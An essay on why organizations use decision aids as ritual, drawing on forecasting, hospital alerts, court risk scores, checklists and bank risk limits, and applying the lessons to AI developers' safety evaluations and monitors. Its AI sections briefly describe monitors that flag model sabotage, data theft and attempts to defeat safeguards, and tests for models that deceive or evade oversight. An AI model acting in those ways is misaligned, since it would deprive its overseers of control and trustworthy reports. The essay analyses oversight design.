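# Why organizations keep using tools badly, and what that predicts for safety tools at AI developers

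## What makes a safety tool useful for a decision?

Decision-support systems are software or formal procedures that give people forecasts, scores or warnings to use in a decision. Manufacturers use them to forecast demand before ordering stock, hospitals to spot patients whose condition is getting worse, courts to assess defendants' risk before releasing them, and banks to screen payments for signs of money laundering. Organizations often buy or build such a tool, keep it for years, and make much the same decisions they would have made without it. The tool can still look useful to outsiders, because staff run it on schedule and managers cite it in meetings.

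Developers of advanced AI models rely on tools of this kind for safety. Before releasing a model, they test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. While the model runs, they monitor its activity for signs of theft or sabotage. How much protection this testing and monitoring provides depends on what the company does with the results. A tool is decision-relevant if at least one of its possible results would change what the organization does. A ritual is a tool that people use regularly even though its results do not affect decisions.

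### From having a tool to acting on it

An organization can have a tool but not run it, run it but not read the results, or read the results but not let them change a decision. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) followed micro1, a recruitment company whose AI agent conducts live job interviews by video. The company's tool was a scoring sheet covering nine aspects of an interview, from interruptions to frozen pictures, and its reviewers used it to score 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches between March and August 2026. The scores were harder to read, because two reviewers who worked on the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, and the average score levelled off as a result when the stricter one joined. After correcting for the difference, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent's reliability had risen by 0.53 standard deviations over the period.

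It is even harder to tell whether the scores changed any decision. The company's engineers deployed three significant updates in those months, and support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. Zhang and Esposito do not credit the evaluations with this improvement. The company had no unevaluated agent for comparison, and the engineers might have made the same fixes anyway.

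Documents can prove that people used a tool, but proving that it influenced them requires a comparison with what they would have done without it. Forecasters attempt this comparison with a measure called forecast value added, which is the change in forecast error when a step in the process is included rather than left out. Organizational researchers distinguish policy–practice decoupling, in which people do not follow the formal rules, from means–ends decoupling, in which they follow the rules but the practice still fails to serve its purpose.

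### The value of information

Decision theory puts a number on the last step. The value of information is the expected payoff of the best action after each possible result, averaged over the results, minus the expected payoff of the best action without the test. In symbols, with r for a result, a for an action and u for the payoff:

V = Σᵣ P(r) · maxₐ E(u | a, r) − maxₐ E(u | a)

In an example with invented numbers, a company can release a new model or delay it. Releasing gains 10 if the model is safe and loses 200 if it is dangerous, delaying gains 0, and the chance of danger is 4%. Without a test, releasing has an expected value of 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 200 = 1.6, which is more than 0, so the company releases. Now suppose it has a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

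| Test result | How often it occurs | Chance of danger given the result | Expected payoff of releasing | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 87.2% | 0.9% | 8.07 | Release |
| Flag | 12.8% | 25% | −42.5 | Delay, for a payoff of 0 |

A company that releases after a pass and delays after a flag can expect 0.872 × 8.07 + 0.128 × 0 = 7.04. The test is therefore worth 7.04 − 1.6 = 5.44, minus the cost of running it. All of this value comes from the 12.8% of cases in which a flag turns a release into a delay.

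With these payoffs, releasing the model is the better choice if the chance that it is dangerous is below about 4.8%. A flag from the test raises that chance from 4% to 25%. A poorer test that caught the same 80% of dangerous models but also flagged 70% of safe ones would raise it only to 4.5%. The company would still do better to release after a flag, so the poorer test would be worth nothing, even though its results carry some information about danger.

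The good test is also worth nothing if the company will release whatever the result, because it then expects 1.6 with or without testing. Zhang and Esposito prove that evaluation likewise has a gross value of zero, and a net value of minus its cost, if a company has fixed its repair schedule in advance or cannot repair anything. More generally, findings are worthless exactly when the best response is the same under all of them. This is also true for a company that can repair everything at no cost, because it doesn't need to choose what to repair.

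The formula assumes that people use the test well. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explicitly defines the value of a signal as the reduction in expected loss that it could bring if people used it optimally. The 5.44 is in that sense a maximum, and an organization that misreads the test or overrides its recommendation will gain less.

A test's value also depends on whose losses are counted. If a dangerous release causes losses of 200 worldwide but the company bears only 20, then releasing a flagged model is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5 to the company, so it will release the model whether the test flags it or passes it. The test is therefore worth nothing to the company, although it is worth 5.44 when everyone's losses are counted, and reading the results better would not change that.

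A test can even leave a company worse off than having no test. Suppose the loss of 200 already allows for other safeguards that limit the damage, and dropping them would double it. A company that releases every model, but drops those safeguards after a pass, risks an extra loss of 200 in the 0.8% of cases where a dangerous model passes the test. The average loss is 1.6, which wipes out the whole expected gain from releasing unless the company saves something by dropping the safeguards. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows a related danger in a theoretical model where people receive AI advice and can then gather more evidence at a cost. The advice can worsen their final decision by discouraging valuable further checks. This harm cannot arise in the paper's model when there are only two possible states, such as safe and dangerous. But real AI models can be dangerous in many ways, and a pass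 on one danger may discourage a search for others.

### What AI developers use, and who decides

Safety frameworks are meant to connect test results to decisions. In these published policies, developers state which risks they test for and what they will do at given results. Many frameworks set thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk that require a stated action. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the research organization METR, covered twelve companies that had such a policy in December 2025. Nine had set capability thresholds, and nine had named conditions for halting a deployment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes developers that use thresholds as tripwires, where crossing one means no release or no further development, from those that use them as ladders, where each level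 calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a ladder with two levels. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Capability evaluations test what it can do. For biological weapons, OpenAI tests whether a model gives useful help at five stages, from the first idea to the release of a pathogen. It starts with automated tests and can follow up with slower work such as laboratory studies. For each automated test, it sets in advance a score that would indicate the model may have crossed a threshold. The results should inform which safeguards the model needs and whether it is ready for release. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and makes a recommendation.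 The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. The board of directors may reverse that decision.

Tests of behaviour measure what a model tends to do when it has the chance, such as deceive its users or sabotage a task. They should inform how much freedom the model gets, both inside and outside the company. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company periodically assesses the risk from a model once it can no longer rule out that the model could evade basic oversight and significantly undermine human control. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. Releases and high-risk internal uses must wait until "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. Google does not say which people or office this is.

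Model reports collect the evidence about a model and the reasoning behind the company's decision. Developers usually publish one, often called a system card, when they release a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also requires a Risk Report every three to six months that explains whether the benefits of the company's models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide on the development and deployment plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose directors. Both bodies must give explicit approval if the case for going ahead rests largely on a comparison with the risks that other developers' models already pose.

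Customers and regulators read these reports to make other decisions, such as whether to buy or to intervene. A report helps them, and anyone who later checks the company's conduct, if it explains how results lead to actions. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for better reporting, recommends that evaluators state which concrete decisions the results inform and which outcomes would trigger which actions, either in the report or in a plan registered before the test.

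A monitor is a system that watches a model's activity while it runs and raises an alert when it detects something suspect. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor with several stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive acts and attempts to defeat safeguards. Escalation means passing an alert or a test result to someone with authority to act on it. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who must decide whether to let the activity continue. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The stated policy is therefore to pause when in doubt, though practice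 may differ. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

Incident response begins once something may have gone wrong. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes a plan for assessing reports from monitors, employees, users and the press, judging each case's severity, and notifying the right internal teams. Response teams then decide how to contain the damage, and they look for the cause. The company must also decide whether the law requires it to tell the authorities.

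### Tools that never stop a release

Many of these tools will rarely or never stop anything, but that alone doesn't make them useless. In the illustrative example, the test passes 87.2% of models. If ten models are independent, there is about a one in four chance that all ten will pass, and the company will never have delayed a release because of a test that was worth 5.44 each time. A run of passes is likely to last longer when the danger is rarer. Fire alarms in buildings that never burn are useful for the same reason, provided that people would leave if one rang.

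Results can also inform decisions other than whether to release a model. *From More to Better* (2026), a paper on measurement in product development, gives the example of a debugging test that exposes a weakness in a coding agent. Developers can fix the weakness without treating it as grounds to block a launch, while rare but damaging failures might justify a block even when average quality has improved. Each measure needs a clear role in decisions, and the roles can differ. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded from evaluations and expert assessments in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI already required monitoring when models of this class used tools in training and evaluations, and it responded in part by extending that requirement to every use of Astra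 with tools.

Some of a safety test's effect comes before anyone runs it. Engineers who expect an evaluation may fix a model beforehand. If they succeed, the model passes and the final reviewers have no reason to stop it. Developers plan for this kind of early work. OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for the formal finding, and Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels to gain time.

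All these defences depend on some possible result having been able to change what someone did. A long run of passes is weak evidence of this, because a company that would have delayed a flagged model has the same record, until the first flag, as one that would have released it anyway.

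## How did one company misuse a forecasting system for years?

Manufacturers plan production, stock and transport around forecasts of demand, and many buy software that calculates these forecasts from past sales. *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2021) describes how the British subsidiary of an American pharmaceutical company used one such system. The subsidiary, which sold medicines for people and animals, bought the system in about 1997 and kept it until 2015. Its managers believed they were making extensive use of the system, but they overrode it for most of their forecasts.

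The researchers first visited the company in 2004, over about six months. They watched two of the meetings at which managers settled the forecasts and interviewed seven people, including logistics managers, a product manager and a student on a work placement. They also attended two conferences for the software's users and interviewed two of its developers. The company gave them 3,264 forecasts for which it knew the actual sales. Fourteen years after the first visits, they returned to find out how the company had replaced the system. Most research on company forecasting relies on questionnaires, in which these managers would probably have said they used advanced statistical software.

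Before 1997, employees made their own forecasts, often by laying a ruler on a paper graph of sales. A group of middle managers then chose the system over two alternatives by nine votes to one. The company paid about £30,000 for it, according to *Understanding the use of forecasting software* (Goodwin, Lee and colleagues, 2006), the first account of the case. The managers chose it mainly because it was easy to use, although vendors advertised such systems mainly for their statistical accuracy. The marketing and sales staff particularly liked how easily they could change its forecasts.

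### The monthly routine

Three logistics managers prepared forecasts two months ahead for about 350 stock-keeping units (SKUs), the separate items a company stocks and sells. Under the official procedure, a logistics manager corrected the sales history for periods when an item had been out of stock, and used the system to project a baseline forecast from the corrected history. A review meeting then adjusted the baseline for "market intelligence", meaning news that past sales could not reveal, such as a competitor's plans.

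The logistics managers usually replaced the automatic forecast before the meeting. The system could project only straight lines, but the managers believed that a drug's sales follow a life cycle. Sales rise slowly as doctors begin to prescribe the drug, level off, and fall when the patent expires and cheaper copies arrive. The managers changed how much sales history the system used, usually two years but sometimes as little as six months, until the line fitted recent sales. Often they then dragged the line with a mouse until the forecast "looked right". One admitted not knowing how the system made its calculations. The life cycle was also a doubtful reason for so much work, because a straight line can approximate a slow curve quite well over two months.

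The company then reviewed the baselines in 17 monthly meetings, one for each product group. In each meeting, a product manager, a forecaster and staff from market research, finance and the commercial side agreed on the final figures. By a rough estimate, the meetings took 80 person-hours a month, about half of a full-time job.

At one of the two meetings the researchers watched, on animal medicines, the product manager knew that two large customers were about to restock their animals and would need more of a certain drug. Nobody challenged his figures. At the other, on a human medicine, the participants went through the last three months of sales and tried to explain every rise and fall. Much of this was guesswork. One participant explained a strong November by saying that sales were always better in November, then remembered that they had not been better the year before. The group was also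 supposed to estimate how far the news should move the baseline, but it set a completely new forecast instead.

The routine had thus drifted from the official procedure, which is an example of policy–practice decoupling. The managers still called the results the "System forecasts".

### What the adjustments were worth

Gilliland, who worked for the forecasting software company SAS, uses a simple example in *FVA* (2013) to explain how to calculate forecast value added. A naive forecast, which assumes that the next period's sales will equal the last period's, is wrong by 50% on average. The software's forecast is wrong by 40%, and the final forecast, after managers have changed it, by 42%. The software has therefore reduced the error by 10 percentage points, and the managers' changes have increased it by 2. To do this analysis, a company has to keep the software's forecast, the final forecast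 and the actual sales for every item and period.

The pharmaceutical company had not kept its automatic forecasts, so Fildes and Goodwin simulated them by running another program with a similar method on 24 months of sales data. The median error of the simulated forecasts was 14.8%, compared with 14.5% for the baselines made by hand. The logistics managers' work had reduced the median error by 0.3 percentage points, and perhaps less, because a longer sales history might have made the automatic forecasts more accurate. Goodwin and colleagues also checked whether the final forecast was better when a manager had moved the baseline closer to the eventual sales, and found practically no correlation. Replacing the automatic forecasts did little harm to accuracy, but it wasted the managers' time.

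The review meetings achieved more. They changed 62.3% of the baselines and lowered the median error from 17.3% to 14.3%. (The starting error is higher here than 14.5%, presumably because this comparison covers only the forecasts that the meetings changed.) Only 51.3% of the changes made a forecast more accurate, but the share was about 58% for the largest quarter of changes, compared with 45% for the smallest quarter. Large changes were more likely to reflect real news, while many small ones were probably reactions to random variation.

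The direction of a change also mattered. Downward changes improved the forecast 59% of the time and helped on average, while upward changes improved it only 46% of the time and did harm on average. Fildes and Goodwin attribute that harm to optimism. The managers considered running out of a medicine worse than having too much of it, which is a possible defence of raising forecasts, but a company can allow for that risk by holding extra stock. If its stock planners assume that the forecasts are unbiased, as they usually do, forecasts that are too high only add to its costs.

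These figures suggest that the company could have accepted the automatic baselines and held meetings only about products that somebody had important news about. The automatic forecasts barely affected decisions because managers replaced them so often. The system was still useful because it displayed past sales and gave the meetings something to discuss, but according to Goodwin and colleagues, a spreadsheet could have displayed the sales more clearly.

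### Why the routine lasted

The managers knew that forecasting took a lot of effort, and they were not satisfied with its accuracy. The company had adopted Six Sigma, a method for eliminating defects using data, and at the time of the first visits it was running a Six Sigma project on forecasting, which one manager called "a big strategic project". But the managers wanted to improve accuracy within the existing routine. They were sceptical when a researcher suggested that they might need a different system that could model life cycles.

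They also had little evidence that anything was wrong. Without the automatic forecasts, they could not check whether their own baselines were better. In SAS's *The difficult step in effecting forecasting process change (1 of 2)*, Gilliland calls this omission extremely common. Nobody had worked out how much value the meetings added, although the company had the data to do so: it gave the researchers the baselines, the final forecasts and the actual sales. The forecasters had no training in statistical forecasting and very little in using the system, and the manual had disappeared long before.

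Psychological research suggests a reason why the managers distrusted the automatic forecasts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people soon lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, but are more forgiving of human mistakes. They named this tendency algorithm aversion. In an experiment by Önkal and colleagues (2009), participants changed a forecast more when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought the same forecast came from a human expert.

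Demand always varies somewhat at random, so any forecasting system will be wrong month after month. At the pharmaceutical company, some errors were avoidable, because the managers knew about coming events that were not in the sales data. Fildes and Goodwin think these avoidable errors damaged trust in the system even where nobody could have made a better forecast. The managers believed that almost every movement in sales had a cause they could find.

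These managers liked their system, whereas algorithm aversion alone would have led them to abandon it. Fildes and Goodwin therefore distinguish between accepting a system and accepting its output. They cite a later study by Dietvorst and his co-authors (2018), which found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. The managers liked the system because they could easily override it, which also made its forecasts easy to ignore.

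Almost everyone involved gained something from this arrangement:

- Logistics managers had to present baselines that their colleagues would find credible, and by refitting the line they could match the recent ups and downs that the colleagues cared about.
- Product managers gained standing by showing how well they knew their markets. They could also push the forecasts in a direction that suited them.
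- Senior managers wanted timely forecasts from a modern system, agreed by all departments. The "System forecasts" reassured them, and they had no figures on how little the system contributed.
- The vendor could sell the same package to many customers, who adapted the forecasts by hand at their own expense. Customers who had changed a forecast were also less likely to blame the software for its errors, and they went on paying for maintenance and upgrades.

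Even the system's restriction to straight lines helped it survive, because it gave the managers a respectable reason to intervene. Some had other reasons, since sales targets and sales representatives' bonuses depended on the forecasts. Senior managers required written reasons for changes based on market intelligence, but not for changes to the baseline. Goodwin and colleagues saw some evidence that at least one product manager was taking advantage of this. He wanted his sales to exceed the forecast, so he tried to have the placement student lower his baselines, and then asked for few changes at the meeting.

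This account of people's motives is less certain than the accuracy figures because it depends on a few interviews, and the researchers acknowledge that they started with firm views on how companies should forecast. The lack of feedback might largely explain why the routine lasted so long, even if nobody had gained from it. The system cost little relative to the company's turnover, and no report showed the wasted hours.

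### Change from headquarters

The change eventually came from the parent company. Its regional businesses forecast in many different ways, from pure judgment to the British system, and managers elsewhere in the group considered this inefficient. In 2011 the group set up a small central team for demand forecasting. In 2013 it decided that all regions would use SAP-APO, a planning package from SAP, whose software the group already used for other purposes. The group mainly wanted to standardize, and it gave little weight to the British managers' satisfaction with their old system.

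The group considered a few alternatives but chose SAP-APO without testing the accuracy of competing algorithms. Fildes and Goodwin point out that SAP-APO was known to have limited forecasting abilities. Forecasters could no longer alter the system's calculations, though they could still change its results. A manager who led the project estimated that forecasts for established products were now 70% statistics and 30% judgment. He also thought the average error had fallen by about 7 percentage points, but the subsidiary still had no data to confirm this or to show whether the new system and routine were better than the old ones.

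### How typical was the company?

Other companies also override their forecasts often. Fildes and Goodwin surveyed 149 forecasters for *Against Your Better Judgment?* (2007), with help from the organizers of four conferences. On average, respondents said 67% of statistical forecasts were adjusted by hand or averaged with a judgment-based forecast. Only 44% said they checked whether their interventions had improved accuracy. People who attend forecasting conferences may well be more careful than most, so the share of all forecasters who check could be lower.

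*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) examined records from three manufacturers and a retailer. One of the manufacturers was the pharmaceutical company described above, so the comparison is not fully independent of that case. The manufacturers changed 61%, 63% and 92% of their forecasts, while the retailer changed only 14% in one product group and 8% in another. The table shows the errors before and after these changes. A change was in the wrong direction if, for example, managers raised a forecast and sales were then lower than the system had predicted.

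| Companies | Direction of change | Median error, before and after | Mean error, before and after | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Up | 20.2%, 17.6% | 29.1%, 39.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers | Down | 20.7%, 15.7% | 46.9%, 26.6% | 28.3% |
| Retailer | Up | 21.2%, 43.2% | 32.1%, 64.9% | 50.6% |
| Retailer | Down | 25.0%, 20.9% | 40.9%, 28.5% | 20.5% |

Downward changes to the forecasts improved accuracy at both the manufacturers and the retailer. At the manufacturers, upward changes lowered the median error but raised the mean, which suggests that many helped a little while some made the forecast much worse. At the retailer, upward changes roughly doubled both the median and the mean error. The published version, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), likewise concludes that upward changes were much less likely to improve accuracy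 than downward ones.

The retailer's figures also give some support to the people who override, because a naive forecast that repeated the previous week's sales would have been more accurate than either the software or the managers. People can be justified in distrusting a system even if they then fail to improve on it.

A different pharmaceutical company, based in the Netherlands, provides more independent evidence. Its head office calculated forecasts and sent them to local experts in 35 countries, who made their own. The experts' forecasts differed from the statistical ones in about 90% of cases, and 53.5% of the adjusted forecasts were worse. Much of this seems to have been habit. *Properties of expert adjustments of model-based SKU-level forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2009) reports that an expert's own earlier adjustments had about three times as much weight as the model's past errors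 in predicting the next adjustment. Some experts may not have been adjusting the model's forecasts at all. *What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2011) describes a survey in which 22 of 42 such experts did not use the model's forecasts as a starting point.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024), the largest comparison so far, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only slightly more than half of the SKUs, and upward adjustments were again more harmful than downward ones. The researchers found little evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked. The pharmaceutical company's mixed results were therefore fairly ordinary. Its reasons for keeping the routine so long are harder to generalize, because few researchers have followed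 a forecasting system for so many years.

Some companies have done better. Gilliland reports that Tempur-Pedic, a mattress maker, stopped requiring its salespeople to adjust every forecast and instead challenged them to beat the computer. They then made fewer frivolous changes. At Cisco, senior managers' dashboards showed forecast value added, and the forecasting team used it to decide which products needed its attention and which could be left to a naive forecast. *Forecast quality improvement with Action Research* (Phillips and Nikolopoulos, 2019) describes a company that worked closely with researchers to improve how its staff understood and used forecasts, and made substantial savings.

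## Does the same happen with alerts, risk scores and other decision aids?

The pharmaceutical company mostly lost time by overriding its forecasts. People in hospitals, courts and banks also often override decision aids, and mistakes there can lead to deaths, years in prison or billions of dollars in losses. As with the forecasts, some overrides are justified, so override rates alone cannot show that people are misusing a tool.

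### Drug alerts in hospitals

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software can check the order against the patient's record and alert the doctor to an allergy, a wrong dose or a dangerous interaction with another drug. Clinicians override most of these alerts. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Phansalkar and colleagues, who found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts across healthcare systems, with a median of 87%.

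The usual explanation is alert fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from seeing too many warnings, most of them unimportant. The same review cites a study by Ancker and colleagues in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert when they saw more of them per patient visit. Clinicians can also get into the habit of overriding alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians who have seen many false alarms may overlook the true ones.

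Clinicians are right to ignore many of the alerts. At one large academic medical centre, they received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review classified 92% of these as clinically insignificant, which left about four important alerts per admission. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to give 75% fewer alerts, which clinicians accepted more readily.

An alert can also be correct but useless. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, pharmacists rated most of a system's alerts as appropriate in content but many as irrelevant to the particular patient. For example, a doctor who has already ordered blood tests to monitor a drug interaction doesn't need a warning about it.

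But clinicians also dismiss warnings they should heed. Nanji and colleagues (2018) found that hospital clinicians overrode about 73% of the alerts in the study, and that about 60% of these overrides were appropriate. By that estimate, clinicians wrongly dismissed about 29% of the alerts.

How strongly the software intervenes also matters. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered them, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped only 1% (517 of 52,146). Doctors could have worked almost exactly as before without the reminders. The levels covered different kinds of error, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stronger intervention.

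### Risk scores in court

Judges in many American courts receive a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. In 2011 Kentucky made such scores mandatory in decisions about release before trial. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months (The Intercept, 2020). But judges "were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said, and by the beginning of 2016 more than half of that increase had disappeared.

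In the early 2000s, Virginia began using risk scores in sentencing for nonviolent felonies and sex offences. The state wanted to keep many low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. A nonviolent offender who scored below a cutoff was recommended for diversion (a punishment other than incarceration), but judges were free to decide otherwise.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just below the risk-score cutoff for recommending diversion with offenders just above it, who should be alike in most other ways. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score therefore affected decisions, but judges diverted fewer than half of the people it recommended for diversion.

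Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders who were eligible for scoring with those who were not, before and after the change. Judges sentenced people with high scores to more incarceration and people with low scores to less, so incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not fall overall. If the scores had improved the judges' predictions, this shift should have reduced crime, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending declined. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

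When judges departed from the scores, they tended to favor young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so they receive higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones, but it rose by 4. The judges were also weighing blame, which the score did not measure, so they were not necessarily predicting badly.

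Another defensible reason for the weak effect is that reoffending is hard to predict. Even under ideal conditions, Stevenson and Doleac's predictions explained less than 3% of its variation, although the scores did sort many defendants by risk. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) discusses a lack of treatment programmes as another possible reason, since judges who want to divert defendants need somewhere to send them.

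Virginia designed its risk score for sex offenders only to permit longer sentences for those at high risk, but sentences for sex offenders became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores may have protected judges politically, since a judge who can point to one has less to fear from being lenient. Several judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

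Kentucky later took some release decisions away from judges. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, studied a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without bail. The programme reduced the total hours that arrested people spent in detention by 43%. The share who failed to appear in court rose by 3.3 percentage points, while rearrests rose by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. Automatic release stops judges from drifting back to old habits, but it also stops them from detaining someone for a good reason that the rule overlooks.

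### The surgical checklist

Surgical teams use a safety checklist to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient has received antibiotics. Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested the World Health Organization's version in eight hospitals around the world. According to a summary in Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World*, deaths within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

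Many health systems then adopted checklists, and Ontario made them mandatory. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 operations in the three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with 106,370 in the three months after. Adjusted for differences between patients, the complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82% and the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65%, and neither change was statistically significant. The study was large enough to rule out a halving of deaths like the one Haynes and colleagues found, but not a small benefit.

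Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, doubted this in an editorial published with the study and quoted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Staff can tick every box without having the conversations the checklist should prompt, and Leape thought Ontario's teams had probably not really used it. If he was right, Ontario is an example of policy–practice decoupling. If the teams did use the checklist and it still didn't help, this is means–ends decoupling. The hospitals' own reports can't be used to tell which happened, because a box ticked after a real check looks the same as one ticked out of habit.

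Some evidence counts against Leape's explanation. The hospitals in the first study improved even though their teams did not complete every item either, so imperfect use alone may not explain Ontario's result. The original gains may have been overestimated, because the study compared outcomes before and after the change without a control group, and other improvements can be mistaken for the effect of the change. Ontario's study has the same weakness, but it included nearly all the province's hospitals, not just a few enthusiastic ones. Its patients were also at lower risk from the start, which left less room for improvement.

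Another checklist was associated with a longer-lasting improvement. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* contrasts Ontario with a programme by Peter Pronovost and colleagues to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters in 108 intensive care units in Michigan. The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. Michigan's teams also received regular figures on their own infections, and staff could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. The programme had no control group, so how much of the fall came from the checklist is unknown.

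### Risk limits at JPMorgan

Banks limit how much risk their traders may take and check every day whether traders are within the limits. After a breach, someone should reduce the risk or explicitly decide to accept it. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, made the trades. Competitors called the trader responsible the "London Whale" because the positions were so large.

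JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office breached its risk limits and advisory levels more than 330 times between January and April 2012, according to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations report *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The bank's systems detected the breaches and its staff reported them, but managers often questioned the measure, raised the limit or let the breach continue, while the traders added to their positions.

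One of the main limits applied to value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only about one day in twenty. In January 2012 the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its limit for four days in a row. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the limit. At the end of the month the office introduced a new model, which halved its measured value at risk from $132 million to $66 million and ended the breach without making the trades any safer. The portfolio roughly tripled in size during the first quarter, and in May the bank went back to the old model.

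The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that the office had manipulated its models. The bank's own model reviewers had approved the new model, but the office had pressed them to hurry, and the calculations depended on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand. Staff had started work on the new model before the January breach, however, and some of them sincerely believed that the old one exaggerated the risk. Even if everyone involved was sincere, they had much more reason to look for faults in a model that restricted their trading than in one that permitted it.

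Another risk measure indicated in February that the trades could lose $6.3 billion. A senior risk manager dismissed this as "garbage", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors*, which summarizes press coverage of the Senate report. The eventual loss was close to that figure, partly by luck, because the measure estimated an extreme loss over a year and not the most likely one. Still, a surprising figure that large was a reason to examine the trades as well as the measure.

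### Prediction markets inside companies

In a corporate prediction market, employees bet on questions such as whether a product will launch on time, usually with play money. If a contract that pays 1 unit for an on-time launch trades at 0.3, the price implies a chance of about 30%. Companies hope the bets will reveal what employees know but are reluctant to tell their managers.

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studied prediction markets at three companies. Google opened its markets to all employees, Ford opened its markets to departments with relevant expertise, and Koch Industries, a producer of basic materials, invited 58 selected people. The paper compared each market's forecasts with those of an expert at the same company, using mean squared error, which penalizes large mistakes heavily.

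| Company | What the markets forecast | Source of the expert forecast | Market's error relative to the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Weekly car sales | Official sales forecaster | 26% lower |
| Google | Demand for products | Ranges that an expert set for the bets | 27% lower |
| Koch | Economic figures | Ranges or midpoints that an expert set for the bets | 8–9% lower |

The comparison with Ford is the most demanding because the company relied on the official forecasts to plan production, whereas the experts at Google and Koch may have put less effort into their estimates. The Ford comparison is also the least certain statistically, with only 78 forecasts and a p-value of 0.104. Google's markets were too optimistic, especially about whether projects would finish on time, but this bias faded as experienced traders bet against it.

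The markets did influence some decisions. Google had missed a target to hire a senior executive for six quarters in a row, and employees betting on the target gave it poor odds. An executive acknowledged the bets at a company meeting and announced changes to the plan, and Google made the hire that quarter. Ford said it had dropped plans for a bike carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner partly because of its market.

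But Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four other companies where senior managers had a prediction market shut down or restricted after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects, which the researchers could not name, became a well-known failure.

Companies may close internal prediction markets for several reasons. Managers may not want anyone to measure a project's prospects while the results could still embarrass them. But they may also know about the problems already, in which case the market would mainly discourage employees. At a publicly traded company, a market can create inside information, which the company might have to disclose or stop its employees from trading on. Google avoided markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. Four anecdotes cannot show which reason is most common.

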